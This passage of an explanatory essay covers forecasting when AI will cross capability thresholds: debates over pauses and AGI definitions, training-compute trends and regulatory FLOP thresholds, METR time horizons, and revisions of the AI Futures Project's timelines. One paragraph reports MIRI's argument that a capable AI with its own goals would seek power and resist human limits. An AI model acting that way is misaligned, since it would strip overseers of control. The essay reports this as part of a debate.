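Other proposals would only slow progress. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes a debate over whether to "pace the frontier" by deliberately slowing or pausing AI development. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, report that the AI executives Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk now back calls to slow down, perhaps for self-serving reasons. A slowdown lowers the drift and a five-year pause adds five years to the date, but neither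 prevents the crossing. There is also political pressure in the other direction. President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, according to Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*

A ban in one country may not stop progress elsewhere. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI knowledge spreads quickly between countries. They estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones at the time. Suppose two countries make the same progress and each has an independent 2% yearly chance of stopping for good. With the price example's other numbers, the chance that at least one of them reaches the threshold is 96%, compared with 81% for a single country. An international agreement that stopped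 both at once would remove this increase.

### A threshold that moves away

When the threshold moves, the crossing depends on the drift of the gap between the quantity and the threshold. Suppose the buyer will switch when the product becomes cheaper than a rival that costs a third as much today but is also getting cheaper. In the table, the volatility of the gap stays at 0.15.

| Yearly fall in the rival's log price | Yearly narrowing of the gap | Chance of ever crossing | Mean wait if it crosses (years) |
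|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 100% | 11 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% | 22 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 100% | infinite |
| 0.12 | −0.02 | 14% | 55 |

The product's own price has the same downward drift in every row. When the two prices fall equally fast, they eventually cross by chance, but the median wait is 118 years.

Some definitions of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), broadly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, have a threshold of this kind. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Kapoor and Narayanan object that "humans are a moving target". As AI makes some tasks cheap, those tasks lose economic value and people move to tasks that AI cannot yet do. AI could then keep improving without ever outperforming people at most of the valuable work. That depends on whether people find new tasks faster than AI learns them. A fixed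 list of today's tasks would avoid the problem, but it would be less closely tied to future jobs.

A forecast date can keep moving later even when the threshold stays fixed. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" bias, in which forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they make the forecast, though the evidence comes from a limited dataset. More recent forecasts have moved earlier instead. In 2021, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. A year later they expected it in 2037, and a year after that in 2033. The expected wait fell from 28 years to 10 in two years, whereas it would have fallen by only two years if the forecast date had not changed.

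### Easy calls and hard calls about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is easier to foresee than its date. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish "easy calls" from "hard calls", such as the date, which they say they cannot make. Their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw nuclear chain reactions and wrote a letter in 1939 warning the United States about nuclear weapons, but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years.

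Predicting that a trend will eventually cross a threshold requires that the drift be positive and that none of the obstacles above apply. Predicting when it will cross also requires knowing the size of the drift and the distance to the threshold, and for AI nobody has measured that distance. In *The Problem*, MIRI gives only a loose range. It would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Keep the Future Human's *At the threshold* describes the path to AGI more confidently, as "shockingly short and predictable".

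Szilard's case shows that someone can know a technology is feasible without knowing when it will arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares chose a prediction that succeeded, so the case doesn't show how often such predictions come true. A fair test would also include technologies that experts expected but that never arrived.

Their evidence on timing is stronger. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025. Such errors show that a distant forecast date is weak evidence that a technology is far away, but not that the next threshold is near.

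The easy call also depends on nobody stopping AI development. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable. That objection applies to anyone who assumes a stopping hazard of zero, but MIRI doesn't assume this. It warns of human extinction if governments fail to halt development, and it wants them to halt it.

### Is there a ceiling near human ability?

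MIRI argues that AI won't stay at the human level for long. It notes that in Go, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest within a year. It adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that human brains evolved under constraints such as the width of the birth canal. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that even if a machine needed a thousand sequential transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

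They give a similar answer to the worry that data or electricity will run out. People learn from far less data than current AI and run on about 100 watts, so general intelligence doesn't inherently need more of either. In *But won't we run out of data*, they argue that a shortage would slow AI only until researchers found more efficient methods. They concede that progress in AI techniques may still stall for a time, but think funding is unlikely to collapse as it did between the 1970s and 1990s, because AI now earns revenue and attracts private investment.

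The human brain is good evidence that physics allows human-level intelligence, but not that present methods will get there or that anything can go far beyond it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, and that if it is, it will take many innovations beyond scaling up language models. Sarma and colleagues describe a narrower objection from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks language models that predict one word after another cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan. But LeCun expects a different design to reach it, perhaps within a decade, though possibly much later. If researchers do find another method, a ceiling on the current one will delay the crossing but not prevent it.

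Narayanan and Kapoor propose ceilings for particular tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections and similar events, because such teams are already close to the limit that unpredictable events impose. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason to expect evolution to have made people as good at forecasting as possible. In their 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability includes tools, some of them AI, so better AI also improves the performance of the people it competes with. In their argument, accuracy has a ceiling, and the threshold AI must cross, human performance, rises toward it. This is more convincing for elections than for Go, where a program can keep improving by playing millions of games against itself. The two sides disagree about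 how many important tasks are like forecasting elections and how many are like Go.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the drift. MIRI expects AI to speed up its own improvement, which would increase the drift. Newport dismisses this as an old futurist idea, while Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI cannot remove outside bottlenecks by improving its own design. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits its speed. If he is right, the crossing will be delayed but not prevented. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asks whether better AI could instead transfer what it learns from areas where data is easy to collect.

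### Is there a single threshold?

Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet. Their later guide says that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI will follow the path of past technologies. The two sides are partly forecasting different quantities, since AI's capabilities may cross a threshold decades before its economic effects do.

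Kapoor and Narayanan question whether AGI is a threshold at all. They reject the comparison with nuclear weapons that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable and has immediate effects, whereas experts could disagree about whether a system is AGI even after its release. Forecast dates also depend heavily on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. People may disagree about the date because they have different thresholds in mind, although Sarma and colleagues find that substantial disagreement remains even when the definition is the same.

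Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish capability from power, which depends on what people allow an AI system to do. They think people can keep control of very capable systems by limiting their autonomy. MIRI replies that a sufficiently capable system with goals of its own would try to gain power and resist such limits, so crossing a capability threshold could be enough to cause a loss of control. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale, so a critic can accept that AI will become much more capable without accepting that rapid social transformation will follow.

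Someone who doubts that AGI is a single milestone can still forecast crossing dates for more specific thresholds. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves plan an early-warning system to identify when AI agents reach the capabilities needed to transform particular fields.

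## What can be forecast from the growth of AI training compute?

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its growth has been steady enough to forecast, to within about a year, when it will cross a known level. That growth is much less useful for forecasting when AI will reach a given capability, because nobody knows how much compute that capability requires.

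### Measuring the trend

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If a developer doesn't publish these figures, analysts can estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the length of the run.

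Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps the main public database on AI training compute. The November 2026 update of its *Trends in AI* puts growth in training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth is a drift of 0.70 orders of magnitude a year.

| Growth per year | Drift (orders of magnitude a year) | Years for a hundredfold rise |
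|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 0.78 | 2.6 |
| 5-fold | 0.70 | 2.9 |
| 4.5-fold | 0.65 | 3.1 |
| 4-fold | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| 2.2-fold (half the current drift) | 0.35 | 5.7 |

The date of a hundredfold rise varies by only nine months across the whole interval. A lasting slowdown would delay it much more, because halving the drift doubles the wait.

Training compute suits this kind of forecast partly because developers must build the hardware first. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so satellite images and permits reveal much of the capacity that will be available over that period. The record for the largest training run also can't fall, so it crosses any given level only once, though later models may use less compute.

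The estimated drift still depends on the period and the models an analyst chooses. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the compute of leading models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Over eight years, that rate would produce about 800 times as much growth as a rate of fivefold a year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports New York Times estimates for OpenAI's own GPT series of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. These estimates also imply a high rate, about ninefold a year, but GPT-1 was small for its day, so part of the growth came from catching up with larger models.

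### The first model past each level

Two compute levels have legal significance. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to notify the European Commission and manage the risks, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. In the United States, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, but California used the same threshold in a law passed that September.

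OpenAI's GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute in March 2023. Before any known model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI calculated that the top models would do so in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

Grok-3 crossed the 10²⁶ threshold months later than forecast, but it was larger than the trend predicted for its date. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Fourfold annual growth from there would have passed 10²⁶ in mid-2024 and reached Grok-3's 4.6 × 10²⁶ in mid-2025. Unlike Brownian motion, the record moves in jumps, so one large run can take it well past a threshold.

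The next round number is 10²⁷. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether a developer will release a model trained with that much compute before June 2027. When the question opened, the largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Fivefold annual growth from that level would have reached 10²⁷ around the end of 2025. In October 2026, Parekh's figure for GPT-6 Astra was still just short of 10²⁷. Unless another developer crossed the level without disclosing it, the projection was at least ten months too early. A projection that starts from a record-breaking model is likely to be too early, because such a model is often above the trend.

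Measurement error also makes the crossing date less certain. When Epoch AI inferred training compute from benchmark scores for models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or about half a year of growth at the current rate.

### How many models will follow

A regulator also needs to know how many models a threshold will cover. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) start from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute by model size. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically account for about 90% of it, and those in the next size band for about 9%. To estimate the number of models, they draw simulated models of each size until the compute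 for that size runs out, and repeat this 1,000 times with different assumptions.

| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ | Models above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Each cell gives the median and the 90% range. The number of models is uncertain by a factor of about three, but growth is so fast that this corresponds to only about a year either way in the date when a given number is reached. For models above 10²⁶, the low figure for the end of 2028 is 45, about the same as the median a year earlier. The high figure for the end of 2027 is 81, which is also the median for 2028.

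Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell within the 90% ranges. This was an easy test, because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023. The count for the end of 2024 is a somewhat better test, although they had set the size of that year's largest model to match the data. Their median was 23 models above 10²⁵, and Epoch AI had found 24.

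By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. The number of publicly known models was therefore probably between 33 and 55, on course to reach the range forecast for the end of the year. Only two had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by April 2025, compared with a median forecast of seven by December.

Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 are about 10 and 80 models. The central projection for 2027 is close to the 24 forecast in the table, but both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The database covers only notable models and misses many that used far less compute than the largest. Of at least 324 models above 10²³ operations, only 156 counted as notable.

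The number of models subject to the law may be different again. Some Chinese models may never reach the European market, while a company that modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if the developer fails to give the notice required by the EU AI Act.

A regulator who wants a steadier workload could let the threshold rise with the trend. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest so far would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. But such a rule would exempt a model once larger ones appeared, even if its risks hadn't changed.

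### What could slow the growth

The compute used in training runs has grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing power. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that this supply has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Developers made up most of the difference by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of leading training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year, and together the two rates would increase training compute about 4.6-fold a year.

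Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish with a better model. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months and expects leading runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Growth in training compute would then depend on the supply of chips and the share used for the largest run. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the share stayed constant and the total stock of chips eventually grew at that rate too, the drift would be 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, and a hundredfold rise would take five years instead of 2.9.

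Giving the largest model a larger share of all training compute could make up for this only temporarily. In Kumar and Manning's data, the year's largest model used 46% of the total in 2020 and about 10% in 2024. Returning to 46% would add 0.66 orders of magnitude, or about a year of growth at the present rate. Epoch AI points out that the top developers have been expanding faster than the world's total capacity, which they can't do indefinitely.

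Money may also become a constraint. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year, so higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale. Training Grok 4 cost around $500 million in 2025, and at 3.5-fold annual growth a comparable run in 2030 would cost about $260 billion. Total spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If spending on the largest run stopped rising, better chips alone would take nearly 12 years to increase its compute a hundredfold.

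Data centres now under construction indicate whether the trend can continue for the next two years. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has computing power equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the whole site were used to train one model for nine months at 30% of its peak speed, it could perform about 10²⁸ operations. Meta's planned Hyperion site should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough for 2.6 × 10²⁸ operations by autumn 2028. Fivefold growth from GPT-6 Astra would require 2.5 × 10²⁸ by then. The trend could physically continue, but a developer would have to devote almost all of the largest planned site to a single model, combine several sites, or get more operations out of each chip.

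Each of these sites also needs a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* expects US AI data centres to use 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, from the grid and new power plants. When Epoch AI projected recent investment trends to 2030, the total power demand was implausibly high, so Epoch AI reduced its investment assumptions. It still expects training compute to grow at close to its historical rate until 2030. In its central scenario, investment in the largest cluster then grows by only 20% a year because power and chips are scarce. If chips kept improving at 49% a year, training compute would grow 1.8-fold annually, and a hundredfold rise would take about eight years.

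Good training text may also run short, but this doesn't set a firm limit on compute. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) found that developers can keep reducing errors with a fixed dataset by training much larger models, repeating the data and combining several models. They extrapolate their formula to 10²⁹ operations, far beyond the scale of their experiments, so how much a developer would gain from using that much compute is uncertain.

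### What the figure leaves out

Capability can also rise without a matching rise in training compute. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on the post-training that follows. New methods of reinforcement learning, which reward a model for good answers, then made post-training far more valuable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that developers could use these methods to match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

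OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many tasks. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, pre-training GPT-5 would have taken 10²⁷ operations if OpenAI had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models. Anyone who used training compute to measure capability would have concluded that OpenAI's models had got worse.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months, fast enough to rise from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. Further growth would then require more total compute, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. This prediction was correct, as the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5.

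Reinforcement learning also makes operations a less reliable measure of resources. The model generates many answers during training, which leaves chips idle more often. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. The same chips running for the same time would therefore perform about half as many operations in reinforcement learning.

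The usual figure for training compute covers only the final training run. It excludes experiments, which took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. It may also exclude the compute used to generate training data for a smaller model with a larger one. It also excludes the compute for running a finished model, although reasoning models perform better with more of it.

If developers shift compute from training to running models, how much this delays a crossing depends on whether the shift continues. The drop in the training share that Kumar and Manning assume, from 40% to 30%, would delay a crossing by only about two months at fivefold annual growth. If the share fell by a quarter every year, the drift would drop from 0.70 to 0.57, and a hundredfold rise would take 3.5 years.

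### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The thresholds so far have been fixed numbers, but the best-known attempt to forecast a capability from compute required estimating the threshold too. In a 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

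She based her estimates on "biological anchors". The lowest was the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Between them were estimates for training an artificial network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. These anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, which training compute would take 24 years to cross if it grew fivefold a year.

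Dividing an error in the threshold by the drift gives the resulting error in the date. If the threshold could be three orders of magnitude higher or lower than the best guess, the date could be 4.3 years later or earlier at a drift of 0.70 orders of magnitude per year, and 4.6 years at 0.65. This error doesn't depend on the volatility, so it would be just as large if the trend were perfectly smooth.

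If growth slows, the same error shifts the forecast crossing date further. The table starts from 10²⁷ operations in October 2026. The last column assumes fivefold growth until the start of 2030 and 1.8-fold growth after that.

| Operations required | Years at fivefold growth | Years if growth slows in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10³⁰ | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| 10³³ | 8.6 | 18 |
| 10³⁶ | 13 | 30 |
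| 10⁴¹ | 20 | 50 |

If the best guess for the threshold is 10³³ and could be wrong by three orders of magnitude either way, the possible crossing dates span about nine years with steady growth and 24 years with the slowdown. A more precise estimate of past growth would reduce the uncertainty much less than a more precise threshold would. If the threshold were known to be 10³³, growth rates from fourfold to sixfold a year would give waits of 7.7 to 10 years.

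A forecaster can still turn such a wide range into yearly probabilities. If the threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 14 orders of magnitude between 10²⁷ and 10⁴¹, and compute grows fivefold (0.70 orders of magnitude) a year, the chance of a crossing in the first year is 5%. After ten years without a crossing, half the range has been ruled out and the yearly chance is 10%. A long wait therefore makes a crossing seem closer, provided that compute keeps growing and the threshold is somewhere in the range, whereas it makes a crossing seem further off when the drift is unknown.

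Kumar and Manning's data include three models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by 2021. None was transformative, which rules out the simplest reading of Cotra's lowest anchor. Cotra had given that anchor little weight, and she also expected better algorithms to lower the threshold over time. If reinforcement learning replaces nine tenths of pre-training, it has lowered some thresholds by up to a factor of ten, equivalent to 1.4 years of growth in compute.

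Cotra's 2020 median for transformative AI was around 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had a somewhat lower bar in mind and thought that training that used less compute might be enough. Both reasons concern where the threshold lies, not how fast compute grows. In a published discussion in late 2023, she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for a different target, AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026, forecasts based on compute had central estimates in the 2030s.

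## What can be forecast from the growing length of tasks that AI completes?

An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. If recent growth continues from November 2026, the longest horizon will reach one month of work around September 2027, or around May 2028 at the slower rate of 2019 to 2025. Forecasters have had more trouble predicting the growth rate, which has nearly doubled since early 2025. Horizons in everyday work appear to be much shorter than those measured on tidy software tasks.

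### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Examples include identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of the times of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

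Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the system's time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than h. A fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A system with a one-hour horizon would then complete about 12% of ten-hour tasks and fail about 12% of six-minute ones.

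The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the AI's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

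The people METR timed were also new to each project. On a small set of METR's own coding tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If that ratio held for longer tasks, a maintainer would do a newcomer's month of work in 9 to 33 hours.

### The forecast of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025 and is included in a revised version of the paper. They doubled every 207 days on average, or about every seven months. By extrapolating the line, the researchers forecast that horizons would reach one month, which the paper defines as 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

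The researchers resampled the data 10,000 times to see how much the doubling time depended on their particular sample. Each time they drew task families at random, then tasks within those families, then runs of each task, and refitted the line. The 95% interval for the doubling time was 166 to 240 days.

Resampling tasks accounts well for error from the choice of tasks. If the tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, which shifts the line but hardly changes its slope. But each of the 10,000 lines was straight, so the interval doesn't account for a change in the drift. The interval is also too narrow if shocks accumulate, because it was calculated as if each model's distance from the line were temporary noise.

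The data already showed signs of a faster trend. Among models released in 2024, horizons had doubled every 143 days, and o3's horizon was further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

### Twenty months later

The doubling time has since dropped well below the interval. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated it at about 3.6 months in November 2026. By then, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought them to only about seven hours.

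Getting from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 more doublings.

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 estimate | September 2027 |
| 4.2 months | Average from 1 hour (March 2025) to 27 hours | October 2027 |
| 6.8 months | The 2019–2025 trend | May 2028 |

Even the slowest of these rates now gives a date at the early end of the original forecast. The dates are close together because the threshold is near. They are further apart for a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, where the wait is 22 months at the fast rate and 42 months at the slow one.

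Moderate random shocks would add less uncertainty than the choice between the fast and slow rates, which moves the date when the horizon reaches one month by more than eight months. If the horizon's volatility were one doubling over a year, shocks alone would give that date a standard deviation of about three months at the fast rate.

Other measures also suggest that progress sped up in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically and therefore well suited to reinforcement learning. It found no acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, which it tested without external tools, a setup that had not been a focus of reinforcement learning. But that benchmark has only about a year of earlier data, too little to detect a change reliably. The faster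 trend may therefore not extend to work that is hard to check.

Whether the fast rate lasts may depend on how much more reinforcement learning can grow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on compute. METR's November estimate does not yet show a slowdown.

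Slower growth in training compute would matter more for distant thresholds. Suppose that the logarithm of the horizon grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and that compute growth drops from fivefold to 1.8-fold a year in 2030, as in the earlier scenario. The doubling time would then rise from 3.6 months to about ten. The slowdown would come too late to affect the one-month threshold. For a horizon of 40 working years, it would move the date from May to December 2030 at the fast rate, and from 2033 to 2039 at the slow one. This proportionality is doubtful, because the horizon trend sped up in 2024 without a matching change in compute growth.

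### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has relied heavily on time horizons. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The table shows how the group's expected dates have moved. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, made the two forecasts from around the end of 2025 and August 2026.

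| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Full automation of coding, then superintelligence | During 2027, in the scenario |
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than lose the AI. A *superhuman AI researcher* is a later milestone, reached when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

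Progress was at first slower than the original scenario predicted. A reply in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario's steepest curve required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes in August. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

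They later judged their next dates to be too late. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* why Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder became more than a year earlier within three months. He cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, had impressed him.

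A simple calculation shows the effect of each change. If the 80% horizon starts at one hour and grows exponentially at a steady rate, the old figures give a wait of 69 months. The faster doubling time alone shortens the wait to 50 months, the lower threshold alone to 60, and both together to 44. Kokotajlo's model has more parts, so its dates differ, but a large share of the revision came from a judgment about where the threshold lies rather than from the measured trend.

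By August, the group had become less confident that it could name a threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They began to use other evidence, such as how much AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies, but their forecast dates hardly changed.

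The November revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

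In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the group's most aggressive forecast. Using new methods, they forecast a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much.

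The agreement between those methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them extrapolate the same recent acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public horizon trend shows a smaller change, from task length doubling about every four months in METR's earlier chart to every 3.6 months in the new estimate. Because that trend is fitted to public models over a longer period, it could miss a recent speed-up inside one company, but it doesn't confirm one.

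Over 19 months, the group's expected dates moved from 2027 to the end of the decade, then most of the way back. The dates are for different milestones, which explains part of the movement. But an automated coder comes before a superhuman researcher, so the swing back toward 2027 is larger than it appears in the table. Anyone who planned around one of these dates would have had to change the plan by a year or more within a few months.

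### Has growth started to level off?

We can't tell from the past trend alone which curve time horizons will follow. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites a February 2026 critique by Jonas Moss, who concluded that METR's data aren't enough to distinguish between several trajectories, including a plateau.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest released in November 2025. Their curve stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025, and its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They argued that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth, but did not predict that a plateau would occur.

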